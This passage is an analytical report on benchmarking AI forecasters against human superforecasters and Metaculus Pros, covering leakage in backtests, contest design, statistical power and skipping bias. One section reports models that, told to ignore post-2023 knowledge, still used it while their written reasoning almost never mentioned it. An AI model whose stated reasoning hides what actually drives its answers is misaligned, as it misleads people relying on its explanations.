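On the questions from ForecastBench's 2024 survey, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, with a p-value of 0.15 for the difference. On a snapshot from August 2025, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152, with a p-value of 0.09. The two results are not independent, because the superforecasters had answered only one survey. The system and the superforecasters answered the same questions, so the comparison needed no adjustment for question difficulty.

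Rescaling mattered here too, since the system scored 0.1125 without it, slightly worse than the superforecasters. Unlike the developers of 539, Alur and colleagues also rescaled the human forecasts, trying a range of values for *a*. Their system still scored better, even with the value that gave the superforecasters their best score.

They also measured leakage. An AI judge checked 4,411 search results and flagged 236 as possibly containing later information. Alur and colleagues then checked 502 results by hand:

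| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI judge | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

From this they estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked. But flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample and only 5% of the full set, so the sample seems to have overrepresented them, which makes the judge look better at catching leaks than it was. If 9 in every 421 unflagged results leaked, the full set contained about 89 missed leaks as well as 47 flagged ones, for a rate of about 3%.

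Both rates understate the share of questions affected, because an agent searches several times per question. When Alur and colleagues tried another model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, in their system on a different set of questions, 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. The model scored 0.1076, better than the market's 0.1106, but they dismissed the score as a mirage. If leaks were spread across questions in the same way in the main test, a rate of 1.65% would affect about 7% of questions and 3% would affect about 13%.

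A few leaks could account for the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters. At an average score of 0.11, it would be enough for leaks to make the forecasts exactly right on about 3% of questions. However, most leaks probably helped much less than that. When Alur and colleagues removed every flagged result, the score before the supervisor and rescaling steps rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, it rose to 0.1166. These checks don't cover leaks that the judge failed to flag, but they make it unlikely that leakage explains most of the system's performance.

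In a live test over a week in August 2025, the system also forecast markets that were still open, so their outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 that had closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111. Alur and colleagues said that 64 markets were too few to tell the two apart. Without web search the system scored 0.3609, much worse than answering 50% every time. The live test is good evidence that the system can forecast, but no superforecasters took part, so the claim that it matches them depends on the backtest.

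### Telling a model to forget

If a model could disregard what it knows about events after a given date when asked, researchers could test it on decades of old questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before every model's training cutoff, so all the models could have learned the outcomes in training. The other 276 resolved after every model's cutoff. Each model answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran each combination three times and averaged the forecasts.

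The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two groups of questions. If it had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both. The remaining 52% is a share of the original gap, though it is sometimes quoted as a difference in Brier score. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

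Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem. They still did better on the old questions, even though their reasoning almost never mentioned later events. With the instruction and written reasoning, the gap was 0.097 for models trained to reason and 0.067 for the others. Sometimes the leak was obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023. It answered 100% and cited parliamentary votes to ratify the new membership, although it had been told to use only information from before that year.

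To check whether the old questions were just easier, Li and colleagues looked at how people had done on them. Metaculus users' forecasts from each question's first two weeks scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones. The models scored 0.11 and 0.24, apparently without the instruction.

Another check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, but GPT-5.1 did slightly better on later questions. This is less conclusive than the human comparison, because a model with a later cutoff has also been trained on more of the legitimate background to recent events. Still, the two checks together make leakage by far the most likely explanation. The study tested only prompts, so it doesn't rule out methods that change the model itself.

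### Frozen archives and what they leave open

Researchers have made more progress on preventing leaks through search. Murphy filtered the live web using a search engine's date limit, an AI model that screens results for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. *FutureSim* (2026) replays events using 7.36 million stored news articles instead of searching the live web, because its developers found faults in the date filters of search services, including the one Murphy used.

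*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 resolved Polymarket questions using an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The software checks every document's time stamp and returns only those written before the forecast date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching can therefore help even when it can't reveal the outcome, though it often made forecasts worse on entertainment questions. Most of those were about whether a song would reach number one, and the models wrongly treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence.

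These numbers are hard to generalise because of how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. An AI judge scored how strongly earlier Reddit posts supported the side that won, and the researchers kept only markets where that support was strong. This probably removed many markets where the early discussion had been misleading, so the test may overstate how much searching helps. They also balanced Yes and No outcomes, although 83% of the resolved markets they started from had ended in No. This penalises forecasters who know how rarely such markets resolve Yes. Their results include no Brier score for the market, so they don't show whether any model came close to it.

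The archive also can't remove what a model learned in training. Ye and colleagues used models that predate the test period, so testing newer models will require newer markets.

Bench to the Future 2, by Liptay and colleagues, uses archived web pages instead of Reddit posts. Its developers at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, wrote questions in October 2025 and stored about 10,000 web pages for each. The questions resolved by December 2025. Writing them before the outcomes were known avoids many of the clues that questions written afterwards contain. The table shows scores on the 1,367 questions that all the listed systems answered.

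| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own system | 0.119 |
| Average of four agent runs | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 0.152 |

Liptay and colleagues say that being able to repeat the test helped them build their winning system. If they developed it on the questions used to score it, some of its lead may come from fitting the benchmark. The scores only compare AI systems with one another, so they give no evidence about whether AI beats people.

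Even a large archive may lack a crucial page. Liptay and colleagues ran the Claude agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the archive lacked the key information, the questions were too hard, or the outcomes were unlikely.

Training data can leak outcomes here too. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 when it took the test. The benchmark therefore stopped being a clean test of forecasting for some new models within months of its questions resolving.

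A benchmark can stay ahead of training cutoffs if its developers keep adding questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a program that does this by finding events, writing questions and determining the outcomes for any past date. In the first release, with 287 questions, the best agents matched Polymarket prices on the 54 questions that had them, and three scored slightly better. That sample is small, and the design allows some other kinds of leakage. Agents can search a screened version of the live web as well as an archive, and questions written after the event may contain clues to the answer.

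Researchers can also try to estimate leakage and correct for it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a method that examines how a model's average error changes with the time between its cutoff and each question's resolution. The method accounts for question difficulty with a measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as the crowd's forecast at the time, and aims to produce a leakage-adjusted score with a confidence interval. Leakage is hard to separate from recency, because a model's training data legitimately contains more information about events close to its cutoff.

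The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test date. Ye and colleagues cite several such projects, including a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff. Researchers could test such a model on almost a century of known events, but they would learn little from its score about the much larger systems that people now use for forecasting.

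## Metaculus's contest between bots and professional forecasters

Live tests avoid the leakage that affects backtests, because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due, but they are slow and their samples are small. Since 2024, Metaculus has held six contests in which AI bots and its own professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered the same open questions. The spring 2026 contest compared them on only 99 questions. With so few, the result depends a good deal on chance, and also on which bots the organisers pick to represent AI.

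### The spring 2026 design

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, gives the results of the spring contest, part of a larger tournament for bots. Between 7 January and 15 April, 173 bots took part. Outside developers entered 111 of them, competing for $50,000 in prizes, and Metaculus ran the rest. Metaculus released one question every two hours, day and night, and each stayed open to the bots for 90 minutes. Just over half were yes/no questions, and the rest asked for a number or a choice among several options.

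Each week, Metaculus drew some of the upcoming questions at random and gave them to 10 Pros as well as the bots, with a few constraints to spread out the Pros' work. This random draw is the contest's main strength. Nobody could favour one side by choosing questions that suited it, so the 99 shared questions differ from the other questions only by chance, apart from a few that Metaculus annulled. All the questions resolved between January and May 2026, so the contest provides no evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

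Metaculus kept the Pros' forecasts private so that bots couldn't copy them, though a bot could still look up a market price for the same event. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities for yes/no questions and the average of their probability distributions for numeric questions. Metaculus computed the bot team's head-to-head score against the Pro team, where a negative score means that the Pros did better.

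### Choosing the bots on other questions

Metaculus chose ten of the 173 bots for the team that would face the Pros. It picked those with the highest total peer scores, which compare forecasters on the same questions, and counted only the 198 scored questions that the Pros had not answered.

If Metaculus had ranked the bots on the shared questions, some would have made the top ten partly by luck. Judging by the intervals that Metaculus reports for the leading bots, a bot's average peer score over 99 questions has a standard error of nearly 4 points. If all 173 bots were equally good and their errors were independent, the ten highest scorers would look about 7 points better than they were. Real bots differ in skill and often make the same mistakes, so the actual bias would be smaller. But the gap between the teams in spring was only 1.25 points, so a much smaller bias could have reversed the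 result.

The spring results show that the choice of questions affected which bots made the team. Two bots, cassi and jonahSingerbot, ranked in the top ten across all 297 questions but did not make the team. They had done relatively well on the questions shared with the Pros, which didn't count towards selection. Their places went to laertes and nostreambot.

Metaculus also selects the Pros for past performance, using their records in earlier tournaments. The selection of bots is slightly more exposed to luck, because their qualifying questions came from the same weeks as the shared questions. A surprise in the news could affect both sets, so a bot that happened to forecast in the right direction could benefit in both qualifying and the contest.

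### Unequal conditions

The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of the same period and could not see one another's forecasts.

The time limit probably hurt the bots less than it seems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company with two bots on the spring team, so he has a stake in the matter. The Pros had about seven questions a week to answer. Bots also had the latest news, because they forecast just before the deadline. A Pro who finished on the first day and didn't return would have missed at least two days of news.

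Conferring probably helped the Pros. When Metaculus asked some of them after the spring 2025 contest why they might have improved, they credited learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods more than AI tools. They did have AI tools, though, and de Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. The contest therefore compares bots with people who have some AI help.

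The software gave bots another advantage on numeric questions. People draw their distribution on a screen, while bots submit theirs as data. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivered in a month, some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores without any better knowledge of the outcome. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

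The contest can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of time, teamwork and fresh news. These differences therefore matter more for a claim about who reasons better from the same evidence than for a claim that bots now do as well as professionals who work in their usual way.

### Results since 2024

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score in each contest. The spring 2026 figures come from Wilson's analysis. The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value Wilson reported.

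| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The intervals for the first four scores are too wide to show a trend, although the scores may look as if the bots were getting worse. Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true score could have been about −15 throughout.

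The questions and the opponents also changed between contests. The 2024 contests used only yes/no questions, and Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025. The bots did worse on the new types, scoring −23.2 on numeric questions and −32.9 on multiple-choice questions in the April–June contest, compared with −14.8 on yes/no questions. The Pros had also had a year to practise as a team.

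Metaculus kept one bot running on the model GPT-4o. It came 4th of 55 bots in the first contest, 17th of 44 in the second, 44th of 45 in the third and 82nd of 96 in the fourth. Ranks are a crude measure because the field changed each time, and the model and its prompt changed slightly too. Still, the fall in rank suggests that the average bot was improving, though the gap to the Pros stayed wide.

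The score rose by 18.8 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. This improvement is about four times its standard error, too large to be chance. Metaculus ran no contest with Pros in between, so nobody knows whether the bots caught up gradually or suddenly. The change from spring to summer was only one point, with a p-value of 0.784 reported by Wilson.

Metaculus had not expected the gap to close so soon. In a May 2026 synthesis of its analyses, Metaculus (2026) wrote that bots might soon approach the level of individual Pros, though not of the Pro team. It projected that simple bots with a single prompt would pass the Pros around June 2027. The spring forecasts were already in when the synthesis came out, but Metaculus did not publish the results until September. The bot team came close to the Pro team, while most individual Pros were still ahead of every bot.

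### How many questions a verdict needs

The spring interval of −4.87 to 2.37 implies a standard error of about 1.82 points. Multiplying by √99 gives the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, about 18.2 points. From this, we can work out how many questions a contest would need to detect a gap of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the formula is

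n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass that threshold 80% of the time. If the true gap is the 1.25 points observed in spring,

n = (2.8 × 18.2 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,660

At 99 questions a contest and three contests a year, collecting that many would take between five and six years.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger gaps. Its second column shows each gap in terms of probabilities. For example, a score of −5 means the Pros gave the actual outcome about 5% more probability than the bots did, on a geometric average.

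| True gap | Pros' probability when bots say 50% | Chance that 99 questions detect it | Questions needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points | 50.6% | 10% | 1,660 |
| 2.5 points | 51.3% | 28% | 415 |
| 5 points | 52.6% | 78% | 104 |
| 10 points | 55.3% | more than 99% | 26 |

The contest is therefore large enough to detect gaps like those of 2025, but not gaps of one or two points. Whether such small gaps matter depends on how the forecasts are used, though the difference between 50% and 50.6% would rarely change a decision.

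These numbers assume that the standard deviation stays at 18.2, but with the logarithmic score a single question can change it a lot. If the spring set had included one more question, with the bots giving the outcome 2% and the Pros 20%, the standard deviation would have been about 29, and detecting a 1.25-point gap would have taken more than 4,000 questions. In April–June 2025, the standard deviation was about 42.

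Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 in the summer contest implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The summer result was therefore less precise, even though the score was closer to zero. The summer p-value isn't directly comparable with the spring figure of 0.247, because the spring test was one-sided and the summer test was two-sided. A one-sided summer test would give a p-value of about 0.47.

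Neither season shows that the teams are equal. Combining the two, with more weight on the more precise spring result, gives the bots an average score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. That interval would rule out a Pro lead of 5 points, but not one of 3. Combining the seasons also treats two different bot teams as one.

The choice of Pros adds error too, but probably less than the choice of questions. The ten Pros' average peer scores in spring had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the ten were a random draw from a larger pool, sampling them would add a standard error of about 0.6 points to their average. That may be too low, because the Pros could see one another's forecasts, which makes their scores more alike, and another ten might have reached a different consensus.

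In spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each question were a coin toss, a split that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. But the bots often won by larger margins, and in the average score these nearly cancelled the Pros' more frequent wins.

A count of wins isn't a good measure of accuracy, because an overconfident forecaster can win most questions and still lose heavily on the few surprises. The Pros' 64% win rate is what we would see if they were usually a little bolder than the bots and occasionally scored much worse as a result. We can't confirm that explanation from the published averages.

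### Teams and individuals

The contest can lead to different conclusions depending on whether it compares individuals or teams. In April–June 2025, all ten Pros ranked above every bot. In spring 2026, nine of the ten did. In summer, four did, and Pros held six of the top ten places.

The individual rankings use the sum of each forecaster's peer scores, which rewards answering every question. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, enough to rank fifth by average among all the Pros and bots. It ranked 15th by sum because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its interval was wide, from 11.2 to 35.1, so its true level could be well below that of the weakest Pro. Ranking by the sum is a reasonable way to discourage skipping, but the finding that nine of ten Pros beat every bot partly reflects how many questions each forecaster answered.

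Metaculus notes that luck is a problem in any individual ranking. Here it helps the bots, because the 274 bots in the summer contest had far more chances at a lucky top score than the ten Pros. Four Pros still finished above every bot, so their result is somewhat stronger evidence of human skill than it looks.

Teams usually do better than their members because individual errors partly cancel. For squared error, the gain from averaging has an exact formula. If *q* is the true chance of an event and the members' forecasts are *p*, then

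(average forecast − q)² = average of (p − q)² − variance of the forecasts

Suppose the true chance is 70% and three forecasters say 50%, 60% and 85%. Their squared errors average 0.024, but their average forecast of 65% has a squared error of only 0.0025. The difference of 0.022 is the variance of the three forecasts. The average forecast's error is therefore never larger than the forecasters' average error, and the gap grows as they disagree more. The same holds for the logarithmic score, with a different formula. A median has no such guarantee, but it usually does well because one extreme forecast barely moves it. In this example the median is 60%, with a squared error of 0.01.

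Averaging a team's forecasts can't remove errors that its bots share. Suppose the errors of any two bots have a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible when they use the same few models and read the same news. A team of two would then have 80% of the expected squared error of one bot, a team of four 70%, and a team of ten 64%, and adding more bots could never bring it below 60%.

The spring results fit this pattern. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots all scored about −2. Teams of more than ten did worse, with scores levelling off at about 50 bots. Adding weaker bots raises the average error, and by then averaging cancels little more of it. The effect was large in the summer contest, where a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

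Both scores are correct, but they cover different groups of bots. The −12.08 is for the field of bots people happened to enter, many of them weak, and the −0.26 is for a small group that had already done well. Neither measures what a large AI company could build if it tried, since hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring.

Metaculus used a team of ten bots in both seasons. If it had tried many team sizes and reported only the best score, the result would have overstated the bots' performance. The four-bot team scored highest in spring, but Metaculus says the first ten sizes were too close to tell apart.

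Conferring among the Pros may explain why most of them beat the best bot in spring while their team barely beat the bot team. Each Pro could see the others' forecasts, so their individual scores already included some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots worked alone and gained that benefit only when Metaculus combined their forecasts. Comparing individuals therefore favours the Pros, and comparing teams is fairer. But a client who can afford only one forecaster or one bot would care more about the individual scores.

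### Changing one part of a bot at a time

The bots in the tournament differ in so many ways that their rankings can't show why one did better than another. Metaculus therefore runs its own bots, 65 of them in spring 2026. They all use the same prompt of about 30 lines, search for news, forecast five times and submit a combination of the five. Most differ only in the language model, and some only in the search tool or in how long the model reasons. Their peer scores below are relative to one another, so they can't be compared with the scores in the Pro contest.

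The best in-house bot, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, averaged 11.3 points (interval 7.2 to 15.5). Claude 4.5 Sonnet (8.9), GPT-5.2 (8.6) and o3 (8.5) were close behind. o3 had clearly won the same comparison in April–June 2025. The newer GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5.1, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference is probably noise. The ranking may also reflect how well each model suits the shared prompt.

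More reasoning seems to help. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, and the higher setting won every time. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 at the higher setting and 4.6 at the lower one. If reasoning effort made no difference and the pairs were independent, the probability of eight wins out of eight would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. But Metaculus warns that the pairs aren't fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions, which may have happened to suit bots that reasoned longer. Evidence from 2025 was mixed. More reasoning helped OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3 did worse with it.

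To compare search tools, Metaculus tested the model DeepSeek-R1 with eleven research set-ups. The model scored 3.5 with Perplexity's Sonar Pro and 3.2 with the news service AskNews, with intervals several points wide. Metaculus concluded that no search provider is clearly better than another, and it found the same when it analyzed three earlier seasons.

That conclusion doesn't mean that search makes no difference, since the AIA Forecaster did far worse without web search in its live test. One of the contest's eleven bots did no research, yet its interval overlapped with that of AskNews. A comparison that can't clearly tell a bot with news from a bot without it is unlikely to be able to rank two good search tools. Comparing the bots question by question would be more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap.

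Metaculus has also tried to measure how much developers improve a model's forecasts by adding software, such as repeated searches and checks on the model's reasoning. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with such software beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so it equates the gain from good software with about nine months of model progress. But picking the five best bots and measuring their lead in the same tournament counts some luck as skill. Metaculus avoids this mistake when it chooses the team to face the Pros.

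The rankings of the plain bots are less exposed to this problem. The best one came 2nd of 96 in April–June 2025, 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this as a sign that the software around models keeps improving. The drop in 2025 supports that, but the autumn and spring ranks are both just outside the top tenth, so the best plain bot's relative position hardly changed between them.

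## Open tournaments, where forecasters choose what to answer

The bots and the Pros answered the same 99 questions in their contest. Metaculus also runs an open competition, the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots choose whether to enter and which questions to answer. Several bots have finished near the top, and commentators cite the Cup as evidence that AI forecasts as well as the best humans. The Cup is a good place to look at nonresponse error because its rankings depend heavily on who enters and how much they answer.

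In the Cup, unit nonresponse occurs when people never enter or drop out, and item nonresponse occurs when entrants skip questions. Late forecasts are a milder form of the same problem, because they cover only part of the time a question is open.

Metaculus holds three four-month Cups a year, each with about four new questions a week on current events and $5,000 in prizes. The forecasting prize depends on time-averaged scores, so an early forecast counts for longer than a late one. A bot can answer every question on the day it opens and update its forecasts daily, which few people with jobs can do for four months.

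### One rank, two fields

In the spring 2026 Cup, a plain Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is slightly below the middle. Metaculus bots running Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar results in the previous two Cups.

| Cup | Bot's rank | Among everyone who entered | Among people who answered over 75% of questions |
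|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | 551 people (top 7%) | 51 people (top 73%) |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | 539 people (top 4%) | 42 people (top 55%) |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | 1,130 people (top 3%) | 54 people (top 61%) |

The bot's rank is the same in both fields each time, so everyone who beat it had answered most of the questions. This happens because Metaculus ranks people in the Cup by the sum of their scores. Someone who averages 20 points on 10 questions gets 200, while a bot that averages 6 points on 50 questions gets 300. In spring, 1,076 of the people who finished below the bot had answered at most three quarters of the questions. We can't tell from the ranking how many of them were worse forecasters and how many just answered fewer questions.

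A tournament can also gain entrants without the competition getting harder. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the number of entrants doubled, but the number who answered most of the questions rose only from 51 to 54. If spring had attracted only 551 people, the bot's 33rd place would have put it in the top 6% instead of the top 3%.

The 54 committed forecasters are the better comparison for a claim about skilled humans, but they are a biased sample too. People who do badly early on probably tend to give up, which leaves a stronger group than the one that started.

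### The summer 2026 standings

People took the first two places in the spring Cup, and a bot from Preseen came third. By 20 August, late in the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led, according to de Neufville, and bots held five of the top ten places.

| Place on 20 August 2026 | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
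| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

Chance could easily account for the order. In the spring bot tournament, the leading bots' scores had a standard deviation of at least 30 points per question. A Cup has about 50 questions, so if its scores vary as much, a forecaster's total has a standard error of

30 × √50 ≈ 210 points

The gap between first and fifth place was only 128 points. Cup scores may vary less, because they average over the time a question is open, but they would have to vary much less for the order of the top five to be meaningful.

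Some forecasters keep doing well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay, compared the spring top ten with the summer standings at that point. Two people and two bots were in both top tens, while Preseen-Chestnut, another of the spring top ten, had dropped to 40th. If rank were pure luck among all 1,130 entrants, we would expect about 0.1 repeats. If it were pure luck among 54 committed forecasters who all came back, we would expect about two, and four or more would happen about 7% of the time. The repeats show that committed forecasters beat casual ones, but they are only weak evidence of lasting differences among the committed.

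Observers drew different conclusions from the Cup. Alexander called humans and AIs a "statistical dead heat" in the July essay, and cited both the Cup and ForecastBench for the November claim that AI equals or beats top humans. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches and said they couldn't establish that bots equal human forecasters.

Alexander's conclusion depends on top humans having taken part, which the Cup can't guarantee. A few thousand dollars shared among the winners is a small reward for four months of work, and skilled people may have better-paid uses for their time. Companies such as Preseen have a commercial reason to enter, since a high ranking advertises their product.

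The problem is probably worst in finance. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about financial markets. The essay also suggests that the best human forecasters can probably beat the stock market. Anyone who can do that has little reason to spend time on a tournament, so the bot may have won without facing the strongest human forecasters of financial markets.

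Metaculus avoided this problem in its contest with Pros, which ended nearly level in summer, because it recruited the humans itself.

### What skipping does to a score

Skipping questions can change a score a great deal even when skill stays the same. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions. On 60 easy ones, a forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.05, and on 40 hard ones, 0.22. Someone who answers everything scores

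(60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.22) / 100 = 0.118

A second forecaster is equally skilled but skips 30 of the hard questions. The average over the 70 questions answered is

(60 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.22) / 70 = 0.074

The second forecaster looks much better but knows nothing more. Survey researchers have a formula for this error:

bias = share missing × (average of the answers given − average of the answers missing)

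Here, 30% of the answers are missing, and their average score would have been 0.22. The bias is 0.3 × (0.074 − 0.22), or about −0.044, which is the gap between the two scores. Missing answers cause no bias if their average score would have matched that of the others. If the second forecaster had skipped 30 questions at random, the expected score would still be 0.118.

Organisers can fill the gaps with forecasts of 50%, each of which has a Brier score of 0.25. This raises the second forecaster's score from 0.074 to 0.127, worse than the 0.118 for answering everything. The table adds a bot that answers all the hard questions but crashes on 30 of the easy ones. It also includes a method borrowed from surveys, where organisers average the scores on easy and hard questions separately, then weight the two averages 60 to 40.

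| Method | Answers everything | Skips 30 hard questions | Crashes on 30 easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the answers given | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.147 |
| Fill gaps with 50% | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.178 |
| Weight by difficulty | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

Filling missing forecasts with 50% discourages skipping, since a well-calibrated forecaster never expects a Brier score worse than 0.25. But it penalises a missing forecast by 0.20 on an easy question and only 0.03 on a hard one, so a crash on an easy question draws almost seven times the penalty of deliberately skipping a hard one.

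Weighting by difficulty works in this example only because the example assumes that the ten hard questions the forecaster answered were typical hard questions. People are more likely to pick hard questions they know something about. If those ten had an expected score of 0.15, the weighted score would be 0.090, which is still far too good. Adjusting for the questions' general difficulty cannot correct for a forecaster who knows which questions suit them.

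### How benchmarks treat a missing forecast

ForecastBench requires forecasts for 95% of questions, which limits how much anyone can gain by skipping, but filling the remaining gaps with 50% can still matter near the top of the leaderboard. If a system matched the superforecasters on market questions, where their index was 75.6 in August 2026, but gave no forecast for a typical 5% of them, its score on the Brier scale would rise from about 0.060 to 0.069 and its index would fall to about 73.7. That loss of nearly two points is about twice the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters.

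Metaculus instead adds up peer scores, so an unanswered question adds nothing to the total. A peer score of zero means average accuracy, so this rule treats an unanswered question as an average forecast, which penalizes good forecasters who skip questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes two bots whose average scores would have put them in the top five of the spring bot tournament. One finished 21st because it answered only 137 of the 297 questions, and the other finished 41st because it answered only 51. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points on the 228 questions it answered and came fifth. At the same average over all 297 questions, it would have had about 5,420 points, only 20 behind the winner.

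The same rule gives weak forecasters a reason to skip questions. Someone who averages −10 points per question has a total of −500 after 50 questions but would have had zero by answering none. Anyone who wants the highest total should answer only questions on which they expect to beat the average entrant, so a summed ranking rewards good question selection as well as accurate forecasts.

Ranking forecasters by their average score would have the opposite fault, because someone with a few lucky answers could come first. Metaculus tried ranking its users by average peer score to reward those who concentrate on fewer questions, and later called that first attempt naive.

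Scores can also depend on when a forecaster joins a question. Under an older tournament rule, Metaculus gave forecasters a score of zero for each day before their first forecast, as if they had entered that day's median. Someone who joined a 120-day question after 90 days was therefore scored as if they had matched the crowd for three quarters of it. In the contest with Pros, Metaculus used "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at a particular moment. A forecaster then has either full coverage of a question or none, as Metaculus explains in its scoring guide.

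Metaculus calculates a team's forecast for each question from the members who answered it. The ten Pros missed only six of their 990 forecasts in spring. Six of the ten bots on the opposing team missed 39 of 594, and Preseen-Chestnut accounted for 28 of those. The team still had a forecast for every question, so its score doesn't reflect how unreliable some members were. This is reasonable for a claim about teams, since a client could buy forecasts from several bots, but a client who relied on Preseen-Chestnut alone would have had no forecast for more than a quarter of the questions.

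Missing answers can hide bad forecasts. Metaculus's software rejects a numeric forecast that puts little or no probability inside the question's allowed range. Such a forecast could have lost an enormous number of points, but the bot gets no score for the question unless it submits an acceptable one. Metaculus acknowledges that bots therefore avoid the penalty for their very worst numeric forecasts. This raises a bot's average, because the missing forecasts are worse than the ones that remain. The effect on the top bots is probably small, because Metaculus saw the problem mainly in its own bots running weaker models. The website also stops people from entering such forecasts.

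### Do good forecasters choose differently?

The Good Judgment Project had to score thousands of volunteers who picked their own questions. Between 2011 and 2015, it collected more than a million of their forecasts on over 500 events, as part of a US government programme of forecasting tournaments.

In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) asked whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently, and whether those choices help estimate their ability. The usual scores don't account for these choices.

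If good forecasters answer more questions than bad ones, skipped questions are a weak sign of lower skill. Doing well could also lead people to answer more questions, because it gives them more reason to continue.

If such a link exists, the 54 committed people in the spring Cup would be a stronger group than the other 1,076, and ranking near the middle of that group would be a better result than it sounds. But a bot's high rank among all 1,130 people would partly reflect how many weak forecasters entered and soon stopped.

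### Whom a volunteer crowd represents

Many comparisons of AI with humans use the median forecast of a volunteer crowd as the human standard, but the volunteers are not typical members of the public. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. A system that beats their median has beaten a well-informed group, but a survey of the general population would have produced a different median.

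The Metaculus crowd is even harder to beat than its typical member. Its Community Prediction is a median of everyone's forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. According to Metaculus, this median has an average peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten on the site's global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A bot can therefore beat nearly all the people in a Cup and still be less accurate than their combined forecast.

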